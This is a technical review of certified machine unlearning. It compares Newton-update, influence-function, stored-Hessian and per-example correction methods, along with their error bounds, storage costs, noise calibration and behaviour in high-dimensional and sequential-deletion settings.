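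Marchant and colleagues describe the influence-function version of the update, for which the limit above does not hold. Their counts should still be a fair guide to the Newton update, because at λ = 10⁻³ the two steps differ by about 2% at most.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the published code for the same task in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* and obtained somewhat higher counts. The first retraining came after 232 to 277 deletions in three runs. When they recomputed the running total with strict allowance for the computer's rounding errors, retraining came at most four deletions earlier, so rounding is a minor concern here. They also measured the final models directly and found that the algorithm had retrained earlier than necessary.

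Rubinstein and Hopkins explain why worst-case bounds of this kind are so loose. The older proofs assume a minimum curvature that holds everywhere, and their bound on the distance to the retrained model grows with the cube of its inverse. If the penalty alone supplies that minimum, the bound contains a factor of 1/λ³, which is a billion at λ = 10⁻³. Rubinstein and Hopkins's proof needs only the curvature near the end of the Newton step, where most of it comes from the data.

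### Speed and accuracy

Guo and colleagues timed removal on four tasks. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs, SST consists of film reviews labeled positive or negative, and SVHN contains the house numbers mentioned earlier.

| Dataset | Input to the linear classifier | Time for one removal | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| LSUN | Features from a public pretrained network | 0.48 s | 124 s |
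| SST | Features from a public language model | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN | Features from a network trained with differential privacy | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

For the first three datasets, removal was about 260 to 880 times as fast as retraining. The SVHN ratio is much larger, but it compares updating only the last layer with retraining the whole network.

The LSUN task had a million images in ten categories. The team trained ten classifiers, each to recognise one category using its images and a random sample of the others, so a deleted image did not always have to be removed from all ten. The model labelled 88.6% of test images correctly without support for removal, and 83.3% with enough penalty and noise to support more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1.

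Allowing for the deletion of about 1% of the data raised the error rate on test images from 11.4% to 16.7%, an increase of nearly half. The model has this higher error rate from the start, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion. On SST, where the ordinary model reached 89.0% accuracy, the loss of accuracy was small.

Whether the speed justifies the lost accuracy depends on whether requests must be handled one at a time. Handling 10,000 LSUN deletions that way would take about 80 minutes with Newton updates and more than 14 days with retraining. An owner who is allowed to collect a day's requests could retrain once for all of them, in about two minutes, with no noise and no budget.

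The Newton update can also remove a batch of m examples in one step. The worst-case limit on the remaining error is then 4γm²C²/(λ²(n − m)), which grows with the square of m. The limit for ten deletions in one batch is about ten times that for ten separate deletions, because the batch uses one Hessian for the whole move, while separate deletions recompute it each time.

The difference was less stark in the MNIST experiment. The data-dependent limits grew roughly in proportion to the number of deleted images, for single deletions and for batches of ten. The gradients of randomly chosen examples partly cancel, so the step for a batch of ten is probably about three times as long as for one image. The limit depends on the square of the step, which would make it about ten times as large. This matches the growth that Rubinstein and Hopkins proved for randomly chosen forget sets. For the worst possible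 forget sets, the Newton step's error also has a term that grows with the square of the number of deleted examples.

### Deletions that use up more of the budget

Some examples are much harder to remove than others. Guo and colleagues sorted the MNIST training images by the length of the Newton step that would remove them. The ten with the longest steps were oddly shaped 3s and 8s, and the ten with the shortest were typical ones. A typical 3 has many similar images that support what the model learned from it, so removing it changes little. An unusual digit has few others like it, so the model's parameters must change more to undo its effect.

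With loss perturbation, the noise is the same whichever example is deleted, and deleting an unusual example uses up more of the budget. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, instead fit the noise to the example. The owner trains without noise and records how strongly each example affects the weights during training. When a deletion request arrives, the owner takes further training steps on the retained data and adds noise in proportion to the deleted example's recorded effect.

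On fixed image features, the noise needed for the same guarantee varied about tenfold between examples. A model that receives no deletion requests loses no accuracy this way, but each certificate covers only one particular request, and the noise level reveals a little about the deleted example.

An attacker can exploit the difference by making examples whose removal forces the model to retrain sooner. Marchant and colleagues let an attacker control 20 of the roughly 12,000 MNIST training images and alter their pixels within a small limit, without changing their labels. The attacker chose changes that made the removal step as large as possible, then requested the images' deletion one by one. The model handled about 8 of these deletions before it had to retrain, compared with 132 ordinary ones. Its accuracy before the deletions was unaffected, so the owner could not have detected the attack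 from test scores.

The attack worked equally well when the attacker had no access to the training data and used other digits instead. On four datasets, it cut the number of deletions before retraining by 67% to 94%. The privacy guarantee still holds, because the algorithm retrains whenever the budget runs out, but the owner loses the speed that was the reason for using updates. Exact removal from a linear regression is immune to the attack, because it takes the same amount of computation whichever example is removed.

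### Removal from the last layer only

The limits above hold for a linear model with a convex loss, but most modern classifiers are deep networks. Guo and colleagues split such a network into a feature extractor, which turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which turns those numbers into a label. The owner freezes the extractor and applies Newton updates only to the last layer, so the number of parameters d is the number of features.

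If the extractor was not trained on the deleted data, the certificate for the last layer covers the whole model. For LSUN, the extractor was trained on a billion Instagram photographs and then on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The experiment treated these as public data that nobody would ask to remove, although people who post photographs online may also request deletion.

If the extractor is trained on data that may later be removed, the owner can train it with differential privacy. An (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private extractor followed by a last layer with (ε₂, δ₂)-certified removal gives (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-certified removal for the whole model.

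The house-number experiment uses this mixed design, and most of its ε goes to the extractor. To support ten removals, the team trained the extractor with a tenth of the total allowance for each record, and the last layer's updates added only about a tenth more. An eleventh deletion would exceed the extractor's share even if the last layer had some of its own share left, because Newton updates don't reduce what the extractor retains.

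Frozen extractors remain common. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested one, the language model Llama 3.2 3B, with a 3,073-weight classifier on top that labels text as safe or unsafe. They replayed seven streams of 1,000 deletions each. This last layer is a ridge regression, for which the Newton update is exact.

### Limits of the method

The guarantee requires a strongly convex loss. Without this property, a network's loss may have many minima, and retraining without the deleted examples could reach a different minimum from the one nearest the current weights. Guo and colleagues' method does not support such models, but they suggest that a local analysis of the loss might show that removing a few examples does not move the model to a different minimum.

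The guarantee also assumes that training has reached the exact minimum. According to Benarroch and colleagues, any error left by training carries over into Newton-step certificates, which may become worthless if training stops early. The original paper notes that its result extends to approximate minimisers with a small extra error term, so an owner could start the running total at the gradient that remains after training. For a small linear model this adds little to the total, because standard optimisers can reduce that gradient to almost zero.

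"Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models" also acknowledges the gap between the computed limit and the true residual as a weakness. A limit higher than necessary requires either more noise, which lowers accuracy, or earlier retraining, which takes time. The paper adds that some applications may not need a promise as strong as certified removal, and that weaker definitions could satisfy the people who ask for deletion.

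The update must also form and invert a d-by-d Hessian. The owner can form it before any request arrives, which takes on the order of d²n operations, but can invert it only after a request arrives. The inversion was quick for handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each. For larger models, Guo and colleagues suggest replacing the Hessian with a nearly diagonal approximation, which is quick to invert but drops most of the information about how features overlap.

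## Preparing for deletions in advance: the memory and time the Hessian takes

In Guo and colleagues' method, the owner keeps the training data and, at each deletion request, inverts a new Hessian and checks the remaining error against the retained examples. To do much of this work in advance, researchers have proposed storing the Hessian, its inverse, or a precomputed correction for every training example. Each choice speeds up deletion, but the preparation time and storage grow quickly with the number of parameters d or the number of examples n.

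### Storing the Hessian

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, minimise the average loss instead of the sum, and count any penalty as part of each example's loss. After training, the owner keeps the parameters w* and the Hessian of the average loss at w*, and can discard the training data. A request to delete m examples then takes three steps:

1. Multiply the stored Hessian by n, subtract the Hessians of the deleted examples' losses, and divide by n − m. This gives H, the average Hessian on the retained set.
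2. Compute w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ/(n − m), where Δ is the sum of the deleted examples' gradients at w*.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every parameter.

This is the usual Newton update, written for an average loss. In the ridge example with training values 1, 2 and 6, each example's loss has a curvature of 1.25, including its share of the penalty, so the owner stores 1.25. The owner can then remove the 6 without using the 1 or the 2, by computing H = (3 × 1.25 − 1.25)/2 = 1.25 and w⁻ = 2.4 + ½ × (−3.0)/1.25 = 1.2, the same value that retraining gives.

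The owner needs something besides the model and the deleted example. Suppose one owner averages the numbers 1 and 3, and another averages 1, 2 and 3, so both models are 2. If the person who contributed the 1 withdraws it, retraining gives 3 for the first owner and 2.5 for the second, but neither owner could tell which is right from the model and the deleted value alone. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) use cases like this in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* to prove limits on how accurate any "forget-only" method, which uses only the model and the deleted data, can be. The summed Hessian supplies the missing information here, because it is 2 for the smaller dataset and 3 for the larger one.

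Sekhari and colleagues add noise only at deletion, so a model that never receives a request loses no accuracy. They prove that the update lands within

2ML²m² / (λ³n²)

of the retrained model, where λ is the minimum curvature of each example's loss, L is the greatest length of its gradient and M limits how fast its Hessian can change. This distance sets the noise, through the Gaussian formula in the two-part recipe.

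Like Guo and colleagues' worst-case limit, this bound is loose. For the 3-versus-8 digit task, with n = 12,000, λ = 10⁻³, L = 1 and M = 0.1, it is about 1.4 for a single deletion. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, that means noise of about 6 on every weight, far too much for a useful classifier. Guo and colleagues' tighter limit needs the retained features X, which an owner who has discarded the data no longer has. For a linear model, the owner could also keep the d-by-d matrix XᵀX, which is enough to compute both ‖X‖ and ‖Xs‖. Heinzler and colleagues likewise fit the noise to the retained set, but their method must be able to reconstruct that set when the deletion request arrives.

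### How many deletions a model can bear

Even exact removal can damage a model if the deleted examples carried necessary information. Sekhari and colleagues measure this with the deletion capacity, which is the largest number m such that deleting any m examples leaves the model's expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible.

Suppose a model estimates the chance of heads from 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, 500 of which came up heads, and its loss is the squared error. If 166 people withdraw tosses that came up heads, the retrained estimate is 334/834, or about 0.40, and the extra loss on new tosses is just under 0.01. One more such withdrawal takes it over the 0.01 limit. The capacity is therefore about 166, even though the owner can remove every toss exactly. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems every method has a limited capacity, including methods that can consult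 all the retained data.

Noise reduces the capacity further. For convex losses, they show that a stored Hessian supports at least

m = c · n√ε / (d · log(1/δ))^¼

deletions, where c depends on the loss. Differential privacy, which needs no stored Hessian, supports a number that shrinks with √d instead of d^¼. With 10,000 parameters, the two rates are n/10 and n/100, leaving constants aside.

A Newton update allows more deletions than differential privacy because its noise has to hide only the error left after the update. σ is then proportional to m²/n², so the noise's total length, about σ√d, stays constant if m grows as n/d^¼. Differentially private noise has to hide the whole effect of m examples, which is proportional to m/n, so m can grow only as n/√d. Huang and Canonne proved that no method can exceed the n/√d rate without storing extra information about the training set.

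Later work improved on the d^¼ rate. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* also counts how many deletions a method can handle within a time budget. By that measure, a method that stores the Hessian can handle no deletions unless the budget allows on the order of nd² + d^2.38 operations to form and invert the matrix. The exponent 2.38 comes from the fastest known matrix algorithms in theory. Practical software uses methods that take on the order of d³ operations.

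### Storing the inverse

Suriyakumar and Wilson invert the Hessian before any request arrives and store the result. To delete example z, the owner computes

w⁻ = w + H⁻¹∇ℓ(w*; z)/n

and adds noise. Here w is the current model, w* is the original one and H is the average Hessian on all n examples. This is the influence function, so it takes one matrix–vector product, or d² multiplications. For a digit classifier with 784 weights, that is about 600,000 multiplications, compared with roughly 160 million to solve for a new Newton step.

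The update is less accurate than a Newton step. In the logistic regression example with one weight, it gives a weight of 0.541, about eight times as far from the retrained weight as the Newton update. Its error bound has an extra term, 2m²CL/(n²λ²), where C is an upper bound on the curvature of a single example's loss. Both methods' bounds grow as m²/n², so the guaranteed deletion capacity has the same form for both.

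The owner also needs the deleted example's gradient at w*. Suriyakumar and Wilson store the gradients of all the training examples, which adds nd numbers to the d² of the inverse. Storing w* and computing each gradient on request would add only d numbers, but the owner would then keep a model trained on the deleted data. The certificate does not protect against a thief who copies these internal records.

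Suriyakumar and Wilson tested 5,000 deletions, about 40% of the data, on the 3-versus-8 digit task. Their update was on average 2,611 times faster than retraining and 2,045 times faster than the Newton update, with almost no loss of accuracy. With features from a differentially private network for house numbers, it was 15,036 times faster than retraining but only 17 times faster than the Newton update.

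The paper's error bound does not certify removal at the noise level used for these accuracy results. The experiments fix that level at 0.01, but the bound would require noise of about 3 per weight to delete one digit at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, if the minimum curvature is 10⁻³ and the other constants are as above.

The speed advantage also depends on comparing against a slow version of the Newton update, which inverts a new Hessian for every request. In two-class logistic regression with a fixed penalty, each deleted example changes the Hessian at w* by a multiple of xxᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula can then correct the stored inverse in about d² operations, so the owner gets the more accurate Newton step in nearly the same time.

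The method extends to penalties with a kink, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights exactly to zero. An ordinary Newton update cannot handle these penalties because they have no second derivative at zero. Suriyakumar and Wilson add a small optimisation after each update to account for the penalty. On a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, their method was about 30 times faster than retraining.

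The proof that removal fails after tuning uses a simple case in which both kinds of stored matrix fail. Suppose nine people contribute −0.1 and a tenth contributes 10, and the owner uses held-out examples to choose between no penalty and an infinite one. The 10 makes the average unreliable, so the owner chooses the infinite penalty and the model is 0. When the tenth person withdraws, the inverse Hessian is zero, so the update leaves the model at 0. Repeating the whole procedure without the 10 would select no penalty and give −0.1. For n people the gap is 1/n, but the noise is proportional to 1/n², so as n grows the noise becomes too small to hide the gap.

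### The size of the matrix

For models with many parameters, computing and storing the Hessian becomes the obstacle. Forming it takes about nd² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of d³. Storing its d² entries takes 4d² bytes in single precision, the usual number format for neural networks. The last column below counts the d³/3 operations that the standard method, a Cholesky factorisation, needs to solve for one Newton step.

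| Parameters (d) | Storage for the Hessian | Operations for one Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| 7,850 | 0.25 GB | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 20,728 | 1.7 GB | 3 × 10¹² |
| 1.06 million | 4.5 TB | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 11.2 million | about 500 TB | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| 7 billion | about 196 exabytes | 10²⁹ |

A logistic regression that classifies ten digits has 7,850 parameters, and ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11.2 million. A processor that sustains 50 trillion operations per second would need more than three months for one Newton step on ResNet-18, even if the Hessian fit in its memory. Most of that time would go to inverting the Hessian, since forming it from 50,000 training images would take only about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

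Halving the bytes per entry only halves the storage. *Position* (2025), a paper on software for matrices of this kind, notes that for neural networks, storing even a few columns often takes too much memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one column takes 28 GB at 4 bytes per entry. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) keeps only the diagonal, which reduces both time and storage to the order of d, the number of parameters.

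### Hessian–vector products

An owner can multiply the Hessian by a vector without ever writing the matrix down. The procedure has two steps:

1. Take the gradient g of the loss and compute its dot product with the vector v. The result, gᵀv, is a single number that depends on the parameters.
2. Differentiate that number with respect to the parameters. The result is Hv.

For example, take the loss a²b with parameters a and b, and the vector (1, 2). The gradient is (2ab, a²), and its dot product with the vector is 2ab + 2a². Differentiating this with respect to a and b gives (2b + 4a, 2a), which is (14, 6) at a = 3 and b = 1. The full Hessian there is the matrix with rows (2, 6) and (6, 0), and multiplying it by (1, 2) also gives (14, 6).

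Computing a Hessian–vector product means differentiating twice, so it should take about as long as two gradients. ICLR Blogposts published timings for ResNet-34, the image model ViT and the language model BERT. In the programming library JAX, a Hessian–vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long as a gradient for ViT and BERT.

The owner can also use Hessian–vector products to find s = H⁻¹Δ. The conjugate gradient method starts from a guess for s, uses these products to check how far Hs is from Δ, and improves the guess. The owner stores only a few vectors of length d at a time, but also has to keep the retained data, because each exact product passes over all of it. If each product takes as much compute as two to three gradients, a hundred products would take as much as computing the gradient over the whole retained set 200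 to 300 times, unless each product uses only a sample.

A Hessian–vector product gives the answer for only one vector. In a deletion, that vector is the gradient of the deleted examples, and an owner preparing in advance does not yet know which examples people will withdraw. A stored matrix works for any later vector, so Sekhari and colleagues need to write it out in full. The alternative is to prepare an answer for every training example.

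### One correction vector per example

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, take this approach, and follow each example's effect through training instead of starting from the finished model. Training proceeds in steps. At step t, it uses a batch of b examples and moves the parameters against their average gradient:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ηₜ/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ; z)

where ηₜ is the step size. Now imagine a second run that starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches, but with example u left out. The method estimates the gap a between the second run and the first:

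- If u is not in the batch, the gap changes only because the two runs compute gradients at different parameters. The batch's Hessian Hₜ predicts that difference, so aₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ)aₜ.
- If u is in the batch, the first run also moved by −(ηₜ/b)∇ℓ(wₜ; u), and the second run did not. The gap is then aₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ)aₜ + (ηₜ/b)∇ℓ(wₜ; u).

The gap starts at zero because both runs start from the same parameters. Each step needs only one Hessian–vector product, Hₜaₜ, computed on one batch. At the end of training, the owner stores the final gap for every example. To delete u, the owner adds u's stored gap to the parameters and then adds noise, which requires neither the data nor an inverse Hessian. Since the derivation does not assume that training has reached a minimum, it also applies to networks whose training stops early.

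The Hessians and gradients in the recursion all come from the original training run, so they do not depend on which examples are later deleted. The vector for a group of examples is therefore the sum of the vectors for its members, and ten requests in a row give the same result as one request for all ten, apart from the noise. Retrained models cannot be added this way, so an owner who stored them instead would need 2ⁿ models to cover every possible group.

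The true effects of deleting points do not simply add up. In the ridge example with 1, 2 and 6, retraining without the 6 lowers the weight by 1.2, and retraining without the 2 raises it by 0.4. Those changes sum to a drop of 0.8, but retraining without both points lowers the weight by 1.6.

In the same example, if training starts at 0, uses all three values in every step, and has ηₜ/b = 0.2, the weight goes from 0 to 1.8 to 2.25 and approaches 2.4. The vector for the 6 goes from 0 to −1.2 to −1.05 and approaches −0.8. Adding these two limits gives 1.6, while retraining without the 6 gives 1.2.

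The influence function also gives 1.6. When a convex model trains to its minimum, the recursion converges to a = H⁻¹∇ℓ(w*; u)/n, which is Suriyakumar and Wilson's update.

Qiao and colleagues prove an error bound for strongly convex losses that is proportional to mρⁿ, where ρ is below 1 and limits how much a gap can grow or shrink in one step. This bound would be far smaller than m²/n² if ρⁿ were small. But the proof assumes that the step size shrinks geometrically, and tiny steps barely change the gap, so ρ has to approach 1 and ρⁿ need not be small. The measured advantage of the stored vectors is modest. After 30% of the examples were deleted from a logistic regression, the distance to the retrained model was 0.210 for the stored vectors and 0.247 for both the Newton update and the influence function.

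### What the preparation costs

The three kinds of preparation compare as follows, where E is the number of passes over the data during training. Entries are orders of magnitude.

| What the owner stores | Work before any request | Numbers stored | Work to delete m examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | nd² | d² | md² + d³ |
| Inverse Hessian | nd² + d³ | d² | md + d² |
| One vector per example | En²d | nd | md |

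Qiao and colleagues give n²d for preparing the vectors, which counts a Hessian–vector product on a whole batch as the same work as one on a single example. The timings in ICLR Blogposts grow in proportion to the batch size, so the table counts every example in the batch. Either way, doubling the training set quadruples the work, because there are twice as many vectors and each takes twice as many steps to prepare.

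The vectors take less space than a Hessian only when there are fewer examples than parameters. For ResNet-18 and 50,000 images, they take about 2.2 TB, compared with 500 TB for the Hessian. For the 3-versus-8 digit task, with 12,000 examples and 784 weights, they take about 15 times as much space as the Hessian.

Qiao and colleagues prepared vectors for ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Preparing the vector for one image took 184.5 seconds, and retraining the network took 469 seconds. At that rate, preparing all 50,000 vectors would take about 107 days on one graphics card, as long as retraining the network nearly 20,000 times. The method also needs the parameters from every training step to compute the Hessians. Training for 40 passes over the data in batches of 256 means saving about 7,800 copies of the network, which take up 350 GB. The owner can avoid saving these copies by updating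 all the vectors during training, but then has to hold the 2.2 TB of vectors throughout.

With the vectors prepared in advance, each deletion took 0.6 milliseconds. After 50 deletions, the network labelled 79.62% of test images correctly, compared with 79.63% for the retrained network. An owner who expects deletions from a limited group could prepare vectors for that group only, or a single vector for all of each user's data.

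Qiao and colleagues also argue that earlier methods cannot use Hessian–vector products because the owner does not know in advance which example will be deleted. This is true of the Newton update, whose Hessian depends on the whole forget set. But Suriyakumar and Wilson evaluate every gradient at the original model, so an owner could use Hessian–vector products to compute H⁻¹∇ℓ(w*; z) for each example in advance and store those vectors instead of the inverse. This would also require storing nd numbers, and the corrections for several deletions could also be summed.

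### Measured speed and accuracy

Qiao and colleagues compared the three methods on handwritten digits, using a logistic regression with 7,850 parameters and a small convolutional network with 21,840. They trained on only 1,000 images, which matches the storage figures, since 1,000 vectors of 7,850 single-precision numbers take about 0.03 GB. They then deleted 200 images one at a time. The times below are totals for all 200 deletions, with the accuracy gap to the retrained model in brackets, in percentage points.

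| Model | Stored | Preparation | Deletion | Speed-up over retraining | Storage | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Hessian | 2,550 s | 509 s | 1.34× | 0.23 GB | 86.25% (−1.50) |
| Logistic regression | Inverse | 2,550 s | 23 s | 29.6× | 0.23 GB | 86.25% (−1.50) |
| Logistic regression | Vectors | 220 s | 0.0073 s | 93,376× | 0.03 GB | 87.50% (−0.25) |
| Convolutional network | Hessian | 29,100 s | 5,810 s | 0.12× | 1.78 GB | 83.50% (−10.25) |
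| Convolutional network | Inverse | 29,100 s | 191 s | 3.63× | 1.78 GB | 82.75% (−11.00) |
| Convolutional network | Vectors | 534 s | 0.0268 s | 25,821× | 0.08 GB | 91.50% (−2.25) |

The speed-ups don't include preparation time. Retraining 200 times took about 680 seconds for the logistic regression and 690 for the network. With preparation included, using stored vectors was still faster, by a factor of about three for the logistic regression and 1.3 for the network, but storing the Hessian or its inverse took longer than retraining 200 times. If the owner could collect all 200 requests first, a single retraining would handle them in about 3.5 seconds. Suriyakumar and Wilson point out that the GDPR generally allows a month to respond, though they mention the UK Biobank, a large health database, as a case that calls for immediate deletion.

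The Hessian computations also look much slower than they need to be. For the logistic regression, forming the Hessian takes about nd² ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ operations, which a modern graphics card can do in about a second, but the experiment took 42 minutes. Much of the gap is probably due to the general-purpose software that formed the matrix.

The table's accuracy figures for the network come with a very weak guarantee. Qiao and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻³ for the logistic regression, but ε = 100 and δ = 0.1 for the network. The factor e¹⁰⁰ is about 3 × 10⁴³, so the inequalities could hold even if a test flagged every updated model and practically no retrained one.

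At these settings, the classical formula gives noise about 0.022 times as large as the error it has to hide, so the updated and retrained models would be easy to tell apart. The formula is also not valid for ε this large. Balle and Wang's exact condition requires more than three times as much noise, even for this weak target.

### Setting the noise without retraining

Qiao and colleagues' algorithm adds noise in proportion to the actual distance between the updated model and the retrained one. They acknowledge that the owner can measure this distance only by retraining.

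Their theorem could supply an upper limit instead, but it depends on stable training. The factor I − ηₜHₜ shrinks a gap only if the step size is small enough for the curvature. When the step size times the greatest curvature exceeds 2, the gap grows at every step. In the experiments, after 20% of the examples were removed, the error for the logistic regression was 0.154 at a step size of 0.1 and 28 at a step size of 0.3. For the convolutional network, it rose from 1.7 to 1,647. The gap also grows in directions where the loss curves downward, and neural networks usually have some. Qiao and colleagues write that they know of no popular non-convex problem that meets all the theorem's conditions.

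The basis for the noise in the experiments is therefore uncertain. For ResNet-18, the team added noise of a fixed size, 0.01, instead of deriving it from a bound. For the logistic regression, the measured error after 200 deletions was 0.15. With that error, the formula would add noise of about 0.57 to each parameter, giving a noise vector of length about 50, which would probably ruin a model trained with such a strong penalty. The reported loss was only 0.25 percentage points, so the runs probably used much less noise.

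Another option is to estimate the error from a sample. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) defines the noise by the largest error over all possible forget sets. There are too many sets to check, so its experiments with single deletions use the largest error in a random sample of examples. Each measurement still requires retraining a model, though the owner can do this before any deletion request arrives. The sample may also miss the examples that are hardest to remove, which the certificate must cover too.

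## As many parameters as examples, and many deletions in a row

The proofs by Guo and colleagues and by Sekhari and colleagues suit models with far fewer parameters than training examples, but many practical models are not like this. For example, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, tested a film-review classifier with 12,610 weights and only 25,000 training reviews. Researchers have recently studied whether Newton updates still certify removal when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, and whether they keep doing so over hundreds of successive deletion requests.

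### What breaks when d grows with n

Sekhari and colleagues' bound on the error of a Newton update, 2ML²m²/(λ³n²), shrinks as n grows only if λ, L and M stay fixed. Here λ is the smallest curvature of a single example's loss, including that example's share of the penalty. The prediction loss on one example curves only along its feature vector, so in every other direction the curvature comes from the example's share of the penalty, which is 1/n of the total.

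An owner could keep λ fixed by strengthening the penalty in proportion to n, as Guo and colleagues do. That works when d is small. In a ridge regression whose feature vectors all have length 1, the n examples supply a total curvature of n, spread over d directions. With 100,000 examples and 100 weights, each direction gets about 1,000 on average, and a penalty that adds 100 to each is mild. With 100,000 weights, each direction gets about 1, and the same penalty would shrink the weights almost to zero. The penalty therefore has to stay roughly constant as n and d grow together, so λ falls as 1/n.

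With λ = 1/n, the limit becomes 2ML²m²n, which grows with the training set. For L = 1, M = 0.1 and one deletion, it is 200 at n = 1,000 and 2,000 at n = 10,000, although the true error shrinks. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, find the same conflict in proofs for gradient-based methods. These proofs require the curvature of every example's loss to stay between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum, and even ridge regression cannot meet both conditions when d is comparable to n.

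The older guarantees run into trouble here partly because they cover every possible dataset. Zou and colleagues instead let the certificate fail on a small fraction φ of datasets, and prove that φ goes to zero as n and d grow. The proof assumes that the features follow a normal distribution. The certificate therefore depends on the data being typical, and an attacker can make the data atypical. Marchant and colleagues, for example, designed their tampered digits to be hard to remove.

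The measure of accuracy has to change too. Sekhari and colleagues compare the updated model with the best possible one. When there are only a few examples per weight, even the retrained model is much worse than the best possible one, so Zou and colleagues instead compare the updated model's loss on new examples with the retrained model's.

### One Newton step or two

Zou and colleagues study models, such as logistic regression, that are trained with a convex loss and a strongly convex penalty. Their method takes one or more Newton steps, computing a new gradient and Hessian each time, and then adds noise to the weights.

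Deleting one example moves the weights by a distance that does not shrink as n and d grow. But it changes the score of each retained example by only about 1/√n, because the deleted example's features are unrelated to those of the retained examples. The curvatures therefore also change by about 1/√n, and the error of a single Newton step is about 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. A second step roughly squares the error, to about 1/n.

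Whether an error of 1/√n is small enough depends on the noise needed to hide it. Zou and colleagues set δ to zero and use the noise that Guo and colleagues offer for that case, a form of Laplace noise. Its length is about d·r/ε, where r is the limit on the error. Take n = d = 10,000 and ε = 1, and leave the logarithmic factors out:

- After one step, r is 0.01, so the noise vector has length 100. It changes the score of a new example by about 100/√10,000 = 1, if that example's feature vector has length 1. In the paper's simulations the scores themselves vary by about 1, so the noise is as large as the signal.
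- After two steps, r is 0.0001 and the noise changes the score by about 0.01.

A larger problem does not help the one-step method. At n = d = 1,000,000, the noise still changes the score by about 1.

The simulations used ridge-penalised logistic regression with up to 5,705 weights and between half and twice as many examples as weights. The one-step error fell as 1/√n, as the theory suggests, and the two-step error fell as n^(−1.5), faster than the proved rate. To set the noise, the team measured the error for 100 randomly chosen forget sets and scaled up the largest by a rule of thumb to account for all other forget sets, so the noise level in the experiments is not backed by a proof.

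The paper proves that two steps are enough when the number of deletions, m, is fixed or grows more slowly than n^(1/7). If m grows as n^(1/4), the formula gives four steps. The evidence that one step is too few is weaker, consisting of an upper limit on the error, which might not be tight, and simulations that match it.

Pandey and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, conclude the opposite, that one step is enough if m grows more slowly than about n^(1/4). Their bound on the one-step error is the same, but they use Gaussian noise and define certification differently.

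Under their definition, an investigator tries to tell whether a model came from updating or from retraining. This must be at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on ε, both with standard deviation 1. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 5% of retrained models as updated can flag at most 26% of updated ones. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation r/ε to each weight meets this standard, whatever the number of weights. With n = d = 10,000 and r = 0.01, the noise vector has length 1 instead of 100, and it changes a new example's score by about 0.01.

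Laplace noise has to be so much larger because δ = 0 requires the ratio between the two probabilities to stay within e^ε for every outcome, even when the noise points straight from one model to the other. Such alignment almost never happens in 10,000 dimensions, because a random vector is nearly always almost at right angles to any given direction. On a typical draw the ratio is only about e^(0.01).

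The two values of ε are on different scales. By Balle and Wang's exact condition, the usual certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ requires noise of 3.7r, compared with r for Gaussian certification at ε = 1. Since the factor of 3.7 does not depend on d, a single step also satisfies the usual definition with a small positive δ, and the second step is needed only if δ must be exactly zero.

Pandey and colleagues compared Laplace and Gaussian noise after one Newton step, with n = d between 500 and 5,000 and a nominal ε of 0.75 for both. With Laplace noise, the gap in test loss between the updated and retrained models did not shrink as n and d grew, but with Gaussian noise it fell roughly as 1/√d for 1, 5 and 10 deletions.

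### Why errors need not pile up

In Guo and colleagues' method, errors add up until the owner has to retrain. Shang, Zou and colleagues (*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, 2026) compute the gradient on all the retained data at every deletion, so each Newton step also corrects errors from earlier steps.

Suppose each update multiplies the error left by earlier deletions by 0.1 and adds a new error of 0.01. The error is 0.01 after the first deletion and 0.011 after the second, and it never exceeds 0.0112, however many deletions follow. In the setting that Shang and colleagues study, the multiplier shrinks as n grows. They prove that the error stays under control even when the owner deletes a fixed share of the training set, one example at a time.

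The number of Newton steps per deletion depends on what the owner may keep between requests. After each update, the owner adds fresh Gaussian noise to the model and publishes the result. The noise-free model is a better starting point for the next update, but it still contains traces of the deleted data. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) introduced this distinction, calling the noise-free model a secret state and calling removal perfect if the owner keeps only the published model. Under perfect removal, the next update starts from the noisy model and also has to undo the noise.

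It also depends on whether the certificate covers each release or the whole sequence. Under a guarantee for each release, any one published model is hard to distinguish from a retrained model with the same noise. But someone who collects all the releases can average them. If 300 models all err slightly in the same direction, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of about 17 and leaves the error. A guarantee for the whole sequence protects against this, but it needs noise √m times larger for m releases.

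These choices give four cases. The orders of magnitude below leave out logarithmic factors.

| Next update starts from | Guarantee covers | Error allowed before noise | Noise per weight | Newton steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden noise-free model | Each release | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1 |
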